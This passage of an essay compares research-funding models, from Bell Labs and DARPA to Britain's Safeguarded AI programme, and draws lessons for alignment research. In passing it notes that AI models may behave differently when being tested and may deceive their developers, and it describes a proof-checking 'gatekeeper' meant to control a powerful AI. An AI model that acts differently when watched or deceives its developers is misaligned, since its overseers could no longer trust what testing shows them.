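To find the size of the flow, suppose someone suddenly seals both ends of the line. This traps the energy on it in standing waves, like those on a guitar string. If the line has length L and waves travel along it at speed v, it can hold 2LΔf/v standing waves within the band Δf. According to statistical physics, each wave has an average energy of kT, so the trapped energy is 2LkTΔf/v. The two resistors put this energy onto the line in the time a wave takes to cross it, L/v, so each was supplying power kTΔf.

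The last step is ordinary circuit theory. A resistor with noise voltage V, connected to an equal resistor, drives a current of V/(2R) through both and delivers a power of V²/(4R) to the other. Setting V²/(4R) equal to kTΔf gives Nyquist's formula.

Take a resistor of 1 megohm (a million ohms) at 300 kelvin, which is about room temperature, and an amplifier with a bandwidth of 10 kilohertz:

V² = 4 × (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 10⁶ × 10⁴ ≈ 1.66 × 10⁻¹⁰ volts squared

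The square root is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ volts, or 13 microvolts.

Nyquist's formula for resistor noise is a general law because its derivation doesn't depend on what the resistor is made of. It applies to materials Johnson never tried, including ones not yet invented. It also connects telephone noise with the physics of gases, where Boltzmann's constant comes from. Johnson calculated the constant from his noise measurements and got a result close to the accepted value. Nyquist also worked out that the formula becomes inaccurate at extremely high frequencies, where quantum effects reduce the noise. At room temperature, those frequencies are in the trillions of hertz, far above what telephone engineers needed.

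The same equation is a design tool. An engineer with a 1-microvolt signal across that resistor knows before building anything that noise will drown it, and that neither a better tube nor a resistor made of another material will help. Without the law, someone could have spent years trying different materials. The engineer can reduce the noise only by changing the resistance, the bandwidth or the temperature. Cutting the bandwidth to a quarter, for example, halves the noise voltage.

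Bell Labs faced this calculation again in 1960 with Echo, a large metal-coated balloon that reflected radio signals back to earth from orbit. Pierce recalled that the receiver picked up only about a billionth of a billionth of a watt. At room temperature, the thermal noise kTΔf in a voice channel 3 kilohertz wide is roughly twelve times as much. The engineers therefore built an antenna that picked up very little noise from the warm ground and a receiver that added almost none of its own.

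Johnson and Nyquist published their papers together in Physical Review in 1928, and engineers have used the formula since. Their work clearly meets both of the tests set out earlier, for understanding and for tools.

Johnson and Nyquist's success in explaining electrical noise at Bell Labs would be harder to repeat in alignment. Johnson could measure the noise as often as he liked without changing how it behaved, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Nyquist could build on established thermodynamics, but alignment researchers have no comparable theory to start from, and some of the failures that worry them most have not yet occurred. Still, the episode shows that research on a company's practical problem can lead to the discovery of a law of nature if the company lets someone investigate the cause.

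### The transistor

Kelly wanted the same kind of explanation for semiconductors, materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity only under some conditions. In the 1930s Bell Labs used them in devices that let current pass in only one direction. The engineers bought the copper for some of these devices from one particular mine. Kelly wrote, "It made the best. We did not know why." As late as 1938, the best available theory predicted that current would flow in the wrong direction.

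Kelly hired young physicists who knew quantum mechanics and let a few of them choose their own problems within the field. In 1940 he warned AT&T's management that this research would not "bring immediate results applicable to our business". In July 1945 he reorganized the physics department around the study of solids. One of the new groups, under William Shockley, included theorists, experimenters, a chemist and a circuit specialist.

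Shockley tried to make an amplifier by using a nearby electric charge to control the current through a sliver of semiconductor, but the device didn't work. John Bardeen, a theorist whom Shockley had persuaded Kelly to hire, proposed that charges were getting stuck at the surface and never reached the interior. The group studied the surface instead, and in late 1947 it demonstrated the first transistor. Bell Labs then formed a separate group to learn how to design transistors for particular uses, so that the scientists could continue with research.

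An engineer who only wanted an amplifier might have dropped Shockley's design and tried another, but Bardeen's explanation turned the failure into a new line of research. Some of the credit belongs outside Bell Labs. Wartime radar had created an urgent demand for pure semiconductors, and a group at Purdue University had learned to prepare pure germanium. Pierce thought nobody would have "stood a ghost of a chance of making a transistor" without these advances in materials.

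### Shannon's special favor

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, created information theory, which sets limits on how much information a channel can carry and how reliably. Before the theory made him famous, he had a fairly normal job. He worked on aiming antiaircraft guns, on cryptography and on carrying calls more efficiently, and engineers regularly came to him for advice. Many people instead picture research at Bell Labs as Shannon riding a unicycle down the corridor. The stories about him juggling, building chess machines and working behind a closed door are true, but Gilliam points out that most of them date from after 1948, when he was already famous.

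When Shannon decided to leave for MIT in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor, Hendrik Bode, that his later freedom at Bell Labs had always seemed "something of a special favor". Gilliam adds that he achieved little with it compared with his earlier years. That is somewhat harsh, since his 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess became a founding work of its subject. But his greatest work did come from the years when people were still bringing him problems. Bell Labs gave him his freedom as a reward for information theory, so a laboratory that copied only that freedom would not recreate the conditions in which he produced the theory.

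### The projects that led nowhere

Most accounts of Bell Labs come from its managers and admirers, who remember the transistor better than its less famous work. Invention & Technology warns that people can cite Bell Labs to support "virtually any point one cares to make" about research. Nobody seems to have published a count of its failed projects, so there is no failure rate to compare with a university's or a startup's. Fisk's figure of one or two problems in a thousand is not a failure rate, because he was describing the problems available, not those his researchers attempted.

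Individual failures are on record. Pierce spent years before the war on a vacuum tube that worked by bending a beam of electrons, and it "turned out to be no good", though he learned how to focus electron beams, which helped him design tubes for wartime radar. At General Electric, Langmuir had high hopes for filaments coated with cesium, the best emitters of electrons then known, but another kind of filament won the market for radio tubes. He also tried to use cesium to increase the current in high-power tubes and got only modest results. These examples probably make failures look more useful than they were, because people tend to remember a dead end if something useful came of it later and have mostly forgotten the others.

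A project could also succeed technically without benefiting the company. After Echo, AT&T built Telstar, a satellite that amplified signals and could relay television. Soon after its launch in 1962, Congress gave international satellite communication to a new company. AT&T, which had spent $50 million on satellites, stopped work on them for years.

Limiting research to communication also had drawbacks. In 1932 Karl Jansky, who was looking for the sources of static in transatlantic radio calls, found that some of it came from interstellar space. His discovery began radio astronomy, but according to Invention & Technology, his managers barred him from pursuing it because it lay outside the company's business. They may have been right about the business, but their decision kept the person who knew the subject best from working on it for years. Three decades later the limit was looser. Arno Penzias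 and Robert Wilson used the antenna from the Echo project to measure noise from the sky and discovered the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

Bell Labs was good at abandoning work. Researchers did not need a new grant to change direction, because their funding moved with them. Pierce said nobody really had to tell people to stop researching vacuum tubes, since they became more interested in transistors and lasers. This flexibility probably limited the losses from failed projects, although it doesn't show how often projects failed.

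A protected laboratory like Kelly's can also end up doing work that nobody needs. Pierce warned in his memoir of Kelly that under weak leaders, researchers easily drift away from the company's purpose, while everyone else learns to ignore them. Systems engineers can lose touch with both sides.

### Who controlled the work at Bell Labs

Managers chose the field, and researchers usually chose their own problems within it, often prompted by systems engineers or by colleagues who needed help. One person's judgment could decide the largest questions. Kelly made the study of solids a priority years before it produced useful results, but he also thought Echo was a poor idea, and the project gained support only after he retired and Fisk took over.

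AT&T's near-monopoly on telephone service paid for the research and kept the money steady for decades.

AT&T decided what its scientists could publish, and it usually let them publish a great deal. It had run its own technical journal since 1922, and its scientific reputation helped it recruit people like Shockley, who knew of Davisson's work before he joined. It also had little competition for telephone service, so it lost almost nothing when other engineers learned Nyquist's formula. But Kelly expected strong competition in semiconductors, the kind Goodfire faces all the time, so Bell Labs kept the transistor secret for about six months while it prepared patents.

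## The case for mission agencies: DARPA and the Naval Research Laboratory

AT&T could pay for Kelly's physicists because it owned a telephone network that they might improve. Some needs give no company such a reason to fund research. Nobody could have sold a missile's nose cone on the open market in 1958, and few customers today would pay for a way to align AI systems that do not exist yet. A government can fund such work, usually through a mission agency, a public body that funds or does research to meet a stated need such as defense. Supporters say that a mission agency can start before there is a buyer, and can also fund scientific research when engineers are stuck without it.

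In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs attributes the difference between mission agencies and companies to their incentives. A firm that organizes research across an industry seeks profits, whereas a government can pursue security or general welfare, so Fuchs expects the firm to take a shorter view. AT&T is a fair counterexample, though few firms have been as secure as it was.

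The Naval Research Laboratory, which the US Navy opened in 1923, employs its own scientists. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has no research laboratories and instead pays universities, companies and government laboratories to do research.

### How DARPA works

President Eisenhower founded DARPA in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, to prevent more such surprises. It was called ARPA until 1972. By 1960 it had handed its space projects to NASA and the military services, and it turned to missile defense, the detection of nuclear tests, and materials. When Fuchs studied it, it had just over a hundred staff and a budget of $3 billion.

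DARPA's program managers make most of the decisions. They are scientists and engineers who come from universities or industry for a few years. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney, 2019) treats their authority as central to the model. A manager designs a program, selects the projects and keeps intervening while they run. Outside reviewers may advise, but the manager decides. A manager who will soon leave also has less reason than a career official to protect a failing project.

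Fuchs interviewed more than fifty managers, professors and company researchers about one DARPA office and four technologies for making computer chips. One manager told her how he began a program on silicon mixed with germanium in the 1990s. Jason Woo of UCLA had shown him a chart with two points, plotting the material's band gap (the energy that frees an electron to carry current) against its share of germanium. The manager said, "Two dots don't make a program", and Woo faxed him a third the next day. Woo got a small grant. The manager also phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who turned out to be studying the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million.

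At first the manager may have been the only person who knew what each of these researchers was doing. DARPA then required them to present their work to one another at workshops, although companies could share their trade secrets with the manager alone. IBM took the grant as a sign that it should also put its own money into the idea. Silicon-germanium later went into mainstream chip production, and DARPA moved on to other projects.

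The same manager sometimes paid for competing designs. Engineers can build a chip in a film of silicon that sits on an insulator, and in the 1990s they disagreed about how thick the film should be. IBM wanted a thicker film for manufacturing reasons, so the manager funded IBM to develop a thicker one and Lincoln Laboratory a thin one. Both succeeded. A customer who needs one working chip would seldom pay for two designs, but an agency that wants to know which design is better has good reason to. Alignment researchers similarly disagree about which approach will work.

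DARPA's directors have disagreed about how closely to supervise research. Jack Ruina, who took over in 1961, valued scientific merit above immediate military relevance and arranged funding several years ahead. George Heilmeier, director from 1975, required researchers to answer six questions in every proposal, including how they would measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. Under Tony Tether, from 2001 to 2008, researchers typically had six to nine months to reach a technical target agreed in advance. DARPA then decided in a "go/no-go" review whether to continue. Universities' share of DARPA's money fell by nearly half in those years, and in many programs universities and startups could take part only as partners of large, established companies.

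In Fuchs's account, DARPA's managers used much the same methods as before but applied them to coordinating an industry instead of starting new fields. Many computer scientists at the time saw the change as the end of the real DARPA, but she does not. It may have been useful to the chip industry, but it was a loss for anyone who wanted explanations. Researchers can improve a device in nine months, but that is a short time to find out why something happens, particularly if their first answer is wrong.

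DARPA usually takes an idea as far as a demonstration, and a military service or a company then has to adopt it. Fuchs explains well how managers make this happen, but she chose four technologies that mattered to the future of computer chips, so her study cannot show how often DARPA's programs fail.

### Paying for a science: the materials laboratories

In the 1950s, designers of reactors and missiles kept running into the limits of their materials. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, repeatedly met this problem and was annoyed by it. He asked what was holding back materials science and learned that the field had too few people because universities lacked the facilities to train them. Robert Sproull, a physicist who later directed ARPA, tells the story in a chapter of the volume that contains Baker's *Advances in Materials Research and Development*.

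Universities had also divided the subject among several departments. *Charles Herzfeld*, another former ARPA director, described the field in an interview as "totally dominated by old scientific disciplines" such as metallurgy and crystallography. Industry had done better. *Data on US Materials Research Laboratories* credits William Baker of Bell Labs and C. G. Suits of General Electric with recognizing that the large industrial laboratories had shown the need for teams that mixed disciplines. The government was partly trying to reproduce on campuses what Kelly had built at Bell Labs.

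ARPA got the job because the Defense Department could commit to funding for longer than the Atomic Energy Commission, which could sign contracts for only one year at a time. A university could not sensibly borrow money for a building or appoint permanent professors on the basis of a one-year contract. In July 1960 ARPA signed the first contracts, with Cornell, Northwestern and the University of Pennsylvania, and by 1962 it was supporting twelve universities.

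Two ARPA officials, Yost and Vicars, described the terms that year in *The Interdisciplinary Laboratory Program in Materials Sciences*. The contract they quoted committed each university to "furthering the understanding of the factors which influence the properties of materials" and named no weapon or device. ARPA provided four years of funding and added another year after each annual review, so a laboratory always had at least three years of funding ahead of it. A university that put up a building for the program could recover a tenth of the cost each year. The money also bought electron microscopes and crystal-growing equipment for all the departments to share, and Sproull thought that people learned a lot from one another while using them.

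Yost and Vicars objected to "artificial milestones that are meaningless except to serve administrative purposes". Thirteen years later, Heilmeier made milestones compulsory at the same agency. Governments that copy DARPA usually copy this later version, with its targets and reviews, but ARPA made its largest investment in basic science without them. The agency chose the universities and let professors there decide what to research.

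By 1969 the program cost about $19 million a year. Nearly 600 faculty members and 2,385 graduate students took part, and they published more than 2,000 papers that year. Lyle Schwartz, in another chapter of Baker's volume, shows how the field reorganized. In 1964 eleven American university departments had "materials" in their title and thirty-one were departments of metallurgy. By 1985 there were fifty-one materials departments and seventeen metallurgy departments.

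Some of the research would have had trouble finding money elsewhere. Cornell physicists wanted to study matter within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero, and an ordinary grant program turned them down. They used the materials laboratory's money to build the equipment, and observed unexpected changes of state. Their best-known discovery was that helium-3 flows without friction at such temperatures, which won three of them the 1996 Nobel Prize in Physics. At the University of Pennsylvania, chemists and physicists worked together on organic crystals that conduct electricity like metals. Most of the crystals were already known, but few people had studied both their chemistry and their physics.

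Other results were less impressive. A National Academy of Sciences committee found few papers with authors from different departments, although the program was meant to mix departments. It also found that degrees in materials had grown by 12 to 13% a year in the 1960s, no faster than engineering degrees as a whole. The MITRE Corporation later credited the laboratories with more major achievements than comparable universities without such a laboratory, but ARPA had deliberately picked strong departments, which would probably have done well anyway. Sproull called the program a spectacular success, though he admitted that he was one of the worst people to ask. He suggested a better comparison, with what the same money would have achieved as ordinary individual grants, but there is no way to know that.

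The program's clearest contribution was a lasting community of researchers. *From Materials Science to Nanotechnology* identifies the program's real novelty as its sustained funding of a whole group of laboratories. It also follows the Cornell engineers who later founded other shared centers, including, in 1977, a national facility for making extremely small structures. An interpretability program modeled on this one would buy computing time and access to large models instead of microscopes.

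### Why scratched parts break

No single law sums up what the materials laboratories found, so fracture mechanics is better evidence that a mission agency can produce an explanation. Two government laboratories did most of the early work on fracture mechanics.

A. A. Griffith worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aeronautical laboratory. Around 1920 he was trying to explain why scratched metal parts break under loads that should be safe. Engineers could already calculate how a notch concentrates stress, but their result depended only on the notch's shape, regardless of its size. A barely visible scratch should therefore have been as dangerous as a deep groove of the same shape, but it was less dangerous. For a perfectly sharp crack, the calculated stress was infinite, so a cracked part should have broken under the slightest load.

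Griffith then compared energies instead of looking at the stress at the tip. A stretched plate stores energy, like a spring. When a crack in it grows, the plate releases some of that energy, but creating new surface uses energy. In a wide plate of unit thickness, a crack of length 2a has released an energy of πσ²a²/E, where σ is the stress that pulls it open and E is the stiffness of the material. Creating its two faces has used 4aγ, where γ is the energy needed to make a unit area of surface.

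The release rises with the square of the crack's length but the cost rises only in proportion to it. A short crack therefore stays put, since growing would cost more than it releases, and a long one runs. The change comes where a little extra growth releases exactly what it costs, 2πσ²a/E = 4γ, which rearranges to

σ√(πa) = √(2Eγ)

Everything on the right side of the equation is a property of the material. Griffith made cracks in glass tubes and bulbs and raised the pressure inside until they burst. The stress at bursting, multiplied by the square root of the crack's length, was nearly the same each time. So a long crack weakens glass more than a short one, and Griffith could calculate by how much.

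The formula worked for glass but not for steel. Breaking steel takes thousands of times more energy than creating the new surface does, because the metal around the tip of the crack stretches permanently before it breaks. George Irwin, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, came to the problem through research on armor, where thick steel that should have bent sometimes cracked almost like glass. Around 1947 he proposed that engineers measure a metal's toughness by its resistance to a spreading crack. They could then include all the energy the crack used up without working out where it went.

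Ten years later Irwin restated the idea in terms of the stress around the crack. For a wide plate with a crack through the middle,

K = σ√(πa)

K is the stress intensity factor, which measures how severely the crack loads the material at its tip. The stress σ, in megapascals (MPa), is the pull on the plate at right angles to the crack and well away from it. The crack's half-length, a, is in meters, so K is in MPa√m. The crack runs when K reaches the material's fracture toughness, K_c.

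Suppose a steel has a toughness of 50 MPa√m and the plate carries a stress of 200 MPa. Setting K equal to the toughness and solving for a gives

a = (1/π) × (50/200)² ≈ 0.020 m

The critical half-length is about 20 mm, so the plate breaks when the whole crack is about 40 mm long. If the stress doubles to 400 MPa, the critical half-length drops to 5 mm. It also drops to 5 mm if the stress stays at 200 MPa but cold weather halves the steel's toughness.

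American shipyards had run into this problem during the Second World War, when they began welding hulls instead of riveting them. Some of the new ships cracked. In January 1943 the tanker Schenectady split almost in two at a dock in Oregon, in calm water. Hull steel lost much of its toughness in the cold, poor welds started the cracks, and the sharp corners of hatches concentrated the stress. In a riveted hull a crack often stopped at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull was effectively one continuous piece. Investigators found most of these causes by experiment before Irwin had finished his theory. He could show how the causes fitted together, but explaining a disaster after the fact is a weak test of any theory.

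Predicting the strength of a structure nobody has built is much harder. Irwin's method makes it possible because the stress very close to a crack's tip has the same pattern in every cracked object, and K sets the intensity of that stress. Two cracks with the same K in the same material should behave alike, even if one is in a laboratory sample and the other in a submarine. An engineer can therefore break a small cracked sample to measure the material's toughness, then calculate K for the planned structure, correcting for its shape. Comparing the two gives the longest crack the structure will survive, so inspectors know they must find cracks before they grow to that length.

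The Naval Research Laboratory used these methods on jet airliners that had broken up in flight and, in 1957, on the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Engineers now use the methods for reactor vessels and chemical tanks, which they cannot test by letting some burst. The methods are valid only when the zone of permanently stretched metal is small compared with the crack, and the sample matches the structure in temperature and, often, in thickness. Within those limits, they count as both understanding and a tool.

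Alignment researchers want something similar, a quantity they could measure in a small model to predict when a large one will fail, but nobody has found one.

Pierce had complained of government laboratories that nobody depended on, but the Navy depended on the Naval Research Laboratory and was also willing to let work on practical questions lead to science. Long-distance radio signals bounce off electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere, and naval operators needed to know when the layers would fail to reflect the signals. In 1949 the laboratory sent detectors up on a captured German V-2 rocket and confirmed that X-rays from the Sun help create one of the layers. Herbert Friedman, who led this research, continued it and helped found X-ray astronomy, whereas Bell Labs told Jansky to stop after he found radio noise from space in much the same way.

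### DARPA's Explainable AI

DARPA started working on how to explain AI models in 2017, before language models became widely useful. It had in mind people who have to decide when to trust a machine, such as an intelligence analyst who receives a warning from an image-recognition system or a soldier who works with a self-driving vehicle. The program manager, David Gunning, funded eleven teams to build systems that explain their own decisions and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory helped to evaluate the results.

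The teams were free to try different methods. Some highlighted the parts of a picture that had most influenced a model's answer. Others built models out of readable pieces, or trained a simple model to imitate an opaque one. By the end of the program in 2021, the teams had tested their explanations on about 12,700 people.

In *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program*, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the program's results. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but it was less certain that the explanations helped them do their work. Explanations couldn't improve performance on easy tasks, and complicated explanations could take up so much attention that people did worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Different users also needed different kinds of explanation, so no method was best for everyone.

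These findings are useful, but most are about people. A person may like an explanation, and even work better with it, when it has little to do with what happened inside the model. For alignment, the important question is whether the explanation is correct, and the user's opinion can't settle that. DARPA had asked what would help its users, and it got a good answer and a collection of software, but not a general account of how neural networks reach their decisions.

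### Britain's Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a program aimed more directly at the dangers of advanced AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the program's budget as £59 million. Britain once made government departments act as customers for research, but it modeled ARIA more closely on DARPA, giving directors a large budget and considerable freedom.

David Dalrymple, its first director, published the plan in early 2024. He wanted to surround a powerful AI with a "gatekeeper", which ARIA describes as an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. The powerful AI could act in a dangerous setting only if it supplied a mathematical proof that its actions would be safe enough. People and AI systems would write a mathematical model of the setting, such as a power grid. They would then specify what counts as safe, for example by limiting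 how much the AI's plan may add to the chance of a blackout. The AI would have to produce a plan and a proof that the plan stays within the limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof.

The scheme relies on the fact that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A ball rolling in a bowl must come to rest at the bottom because friction keeps reducing its energy, and we can know this without working out every path it might take. Mathematicians call a quantity that always falls like this a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a neural network that controls a power grid may be very hard, but an AI can search for candidates and the checker only has to test them, so nobody needs to trust the AI.

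A proof of this kind covers the mathematical model, not the power grid. If the model leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the grid may still go down even though the proof is correct. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proofs multiply, people will have to place more and more trust in the specifications and assumptions behind them. The scheme also does little to explain why an AI behaves as it does, and is meant to make such an explanation less important.

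The first plan combined software for writing and checking the proofs, £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning, and trials in industry. Possible areas for testing included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The startup HASH interviewed more than eighty people who work in the supply of medicines and built mathematical models of that supply chain. It has been working with companies in the industry on AI that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

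In November 2025 Dalrymple stopped the machine-learning part just before its final applications were due. AI models had improved so quickly that he expected ordinary commercial ones to have most of the necessary abilities soon, and he thought he would probably reject every applicant. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel the competition until ARIA's technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed in a single call, and ARIA moved the £18 million into the proof software.

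This is a good example of early termination. A nonprofit whose founders had raised money for that research would have found it much harder to stop, and a company might have had a contract to fulfill.

ARIA also dropped the planned second round of industrial trials, though it let the existing projects finish. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. The main application is now cybersecurity. After a first call for proposals closed in July 2026, ARIA began accepting applications on a rolling basis. Under the strict terms in the latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week cycles to build software they can prove is secure, while a separate team attacks it. The program is due to end in late 2027.

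An earlier DARPA program called HACMS is good evidence that this can work. Its researchers put software with proven security properties into real machines, including a helicopter, and the software held up against sustained attacks. The obstacle was that the proofs took so much labor to write, and AI can now write them much faster. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

But the program has moved some way from its founding question. ARIA had hoped to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the program aims to make society more resilient instead. One of Dalrymple's two reasons for the new applications was that AI would change society sooner than he had expected, so the program had to have an effect sooner too. The reasons the directors gave in public are sensible,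 but the program still moved toward work with quicker results, even though it had no customers asking for it.

### The military buyer, borrowed science and the Mansfield Amendment

Fuchs notes that some observers attribute DARPA's success to its having a "single customer", the military. If they are right, DARPA is more like Bell Labs than its admirers suppose. But the military services do not control DARPA's budget and cannot end a program by declining to buy its results. The customer matters more once the research is done and someone has to use the result. ARIA is in a weaker position than DARPA at that stage, because the British government does not build the leading AI models. ARIA cannot make the companies that build them adopt its proofs, so it can only give the software away and hope that they want it.

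Critics can also say that DARPA depends on earlier work by other people. Woo and Meyerson were already studying silicon-germanium when the program manager called. HACMS used an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer) that researchers in Australia had already proved correct. Even Irwin started from Griffith's work. This is a serious objection to relying on three-year programs alone, because they use up what Bush called scientific capital. It applies less to the materials laboratories, where ARPA paid to build up that capital. If Hilton is even roughly right about how little researchers understand of the best models, alignment has very little scientific capital to use, and a government that wants to help should probably start with something like the materials laboratories.

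The Mansfield Amendment is a harder case for supporters of mission agencies. Part of the defense authorization act for 1970, it barred the military from funding research that had no visible connection to a specific military function. The Vietnam War had made military money unpopular on campuses, and Project Hindsight, a Pentagon study of where new weapons came from, had already cast doubt on the value of undirected science. The rule did not last long, but Fuchs thinks it made the government's view of research, especially defense research, more short-term for years afterward.

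Sproull disagreed, at least about the materials laboratories, whose leaders he thought were strong enough to withstand it. The laboratories' later budgets suggest he was wrong. In 1970 the government decided that such research belonged with the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency for basic science, which took over the laboratories in 1972. Their operating budget fell from $17.2 million in 1971 to $12.1 million in 1974, partly because some projects were not transferred. The number of faculty members fell from about 600 to 532 in 1975 and 400 in 1985.

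The science survived. The National Science Foundation kept the long block grants and began to require people from different departments to work on the same problem, which ARPA had only hoped for. But the laboratories had lost their original sponsor without having failed at anything. An agency can protect its researchers from customers but is itself exposed to the legislature that funds it.

### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

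At DARPA a program manager picks the problem, subject to a director who may be as hands-off as Ruina or as demanding as Heilmeier. In the materials program, ARPA picked only the field and the universities. At the Naval Research Laboratory, Irwin's question came from the Navy's problems with steel, but he decided how to pursue it.

Taxpayers fund all of this work, but for very different lengths of time. Explainable AI ran for four years, and Safeguarded AI will have run for about three and a half. ARIA's cybersecurity teams work eight weeks at a stretch. Irwin needed about ten years to get from his first proposal to K. He could take that long because he had a salaried job in a permanent laboratory and did not have to win a new program every few years.

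Publication depends on how close the work is to a weapon. The materials laboratories published freely, and Irwin's theory is now in textbooks. Under Tether, DARPA classified more of its programs and restricted foreign citizens' participation in them. ARIA expects teams that build its proof software to release it under an open or permissive license, but lets teams working on applications keep sensitive or commercially valuable parts private.

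## The case for keeping research apart from customers

Goodfire, Bell Labs and DARPA all chose research partly to meet practical needs. Supporters of an older view think this is a mistake, because research for a buyer slowly turns into whatever the buyer can measure. They think anyone who wants explanations should pay for them separately and leave the researchers alone. Vannevar Bush had a similar fear when he asked for public money without demands for quick results.

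DuPont, the American chemical company, ran into this problem in 1910. Its Eastern Laboratory worked only on high explosives, while its Experimental Station studied anything that might matter to the company in the long run. An executive who disliked the Station got both laboratories to report what they had added to profits over three years. *Measuring the Return on Investment in R&D* (Hounshell, 1998) reports that the Eastern Laboratory used four projects to show a return of about three dollars for each dollar spent. The Station could show no direct return, and its director argued that three years was too short.

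Soon afterward the government won an antitrust case and made DuPont give up much of its explosives business. The Army and Navy intervened because they valued the Station's research on smokeless powder, and DuPont kept all its capacity for making military propellants. The First World War began the next year, and DuPont made enormous profits. Smokeless powder was hardly pure science, so the story supports being patient with research more than it supports keeping research pure. Still, a manager who had relied on the 1910 figures would have closed the Station, whose work helped DuPont keep its propellant business.

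### Why companies pay for too little basic research

Richard Nelson explained in 1959 why Bush's basic research would need outside money, and Kenneth Arrow gave a more general version of the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

Arrow starts from the fact that research produces information, which is expensive to discover and very cheap to copy. One person using it leaves just as much for everyone else, so once it exists, society benefits most from giving it away. But a company that gives its results away earns nothing from them.

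Research results are also hard to sell. The first buyer can pass the information on, and a buyer can't tell what it is worth until he has seen it, but by then he has it for free. Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagines a company that runs elaborate tests and finds that some metal resists heat. The company could perhaps charge everyone who uses the metal because it resists heat. But another inventor might read the result and go on to test related metals, and no one could work out, under any patent law, what he owes the company.

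Companies keep an especially small share of the benefits of basic research because its results are useful mainly as a starting point for other research. Suppose a project costs C and brings total benefits of B, and the company that pays for it keeps a share s of them. The project is worth doing if B > C, but the company will do it only if sB > C. If a project costs $10 million and brings $60 million in benefits, a company that keeps a quarter of them receives $15 million and goes ahead. A company that keeps only a tenth receives $6 million and does something else, although society would have gained a net $50 million.

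Risk makes this worse. Nobody can sensibly sell insurance against a failed research project, because insured researchers would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, but Arrow considered this only a partial solution.

A monopoly like AT&T's may ease the first problem, as it has few rivals to copy its results. But Arrow found that a monopolist can gain less from a cost-saving invention than an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry, because a monopolist sells fewer units and so saves less in total. Suppose people buy 100 − p units of a product when the price is p dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of making each unit from $60 to $50. In a competitive industry the price is $60 and people buy 40 units, so the inventor can charge a royalty of $10 on each and collect $400. Without the invention, a monopolist would charge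 $80, sell 20 units and make a profit of $400. With it, the monopolist charges $75, sells 25 units and makes $625, a gain of only $225. Arrow granted that a monopolist may keep more of the benefit from its research, which can outweigh this disadvantage.

Alignment looks like a severe case of the general problem. An explanation of why models deceive their developers would help every AI company and everyone a deceptive model might harm, and most of those people will never buy anything from the discoverer. The discoverer could keep the explanation secret and use it to sell better monitors, but everyone else would be worse off than if it were published.

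Some companies have funded basic research anyway. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) point out that American companies took it up when the country's universities were behind the scientific frontier. They found that in the 1920s and 1930s, the companies most likely to invest were large ones in concentrated industries, which could keep more of the benefit. That fits the inequality, since these companies had a larger s, and the research seems to have paid off for them. The largest AI developers are in a similar position today, since few universities could afford to train models like theirs and a handful of companies dominate the market.

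Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, describes both his earlier paper and Arrow's as "period pieces", from a time when economists had barely begun to study how technology advances. Their main point has held up, but it is narrower than people often assume. They show that someone other than customers should pay for part of the research, not that customers spoil the research they do pay for. Giving a government grant to a company such as Goodfire could therefore be consistent with Arrow's argument.

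### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave a stronger reason for leaving researchers alone. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagines a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, few pieces will fit together. The helpers do far better around one table, because each time someone places a piece, the others can see what has become possible. A supervisor who decided each move would slow the group to the speed of one person.

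On this account, scientists follow one another's work by reading published results. Each then picks a problem that is hard enough to be worth solving but manageable with their skills and equipment. Nobody above them knows enough to make that choice. A customer who directs the work moves a scientist away from the problem they are best placed to solve. If the customer also wants secrecy, other scientists never see the results.

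Polanyi concluded, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." He recalled that on a BBC program in January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked to name a technical use for the theory of relativity, then forty years old, and neither could. Within months the atomic bomb had released energy in the way Einstein's equation describes. The story illustrates how hard it is to foresee uses, but the scientists who built the bomb worked under closer direction than almost any before them.

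Polanyi also wrote that he was setting aside the work of industrial and government laboratories. In those laboratories, Nyquist explained the noise in resistors and Irwin worked out when cracks spread, both starting from problems that mattered to their employers. So people can shape science to some extent. A more modest claim still holds, that a manager can choose a promising subject but is bad at guessing which line of work within it will succeed. An Exxon researcher once asked Hounshell about a story that DuPont had ranked its technologies and followed them for fifteen years. In the story, about eight of the top ten failed and roughly as many of the bottom ten succeeded. Hounshell said it was essentially correct.

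Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, likewise takes the warnings about economic influence seriously but argues for more moderate conclusions. Polanyi himself thought private money was as good as public money as long as scientific opinion decided who received it, a condition few customers would accept.

### Woods, Hobbhahn, Gao and Safe Superintelligence

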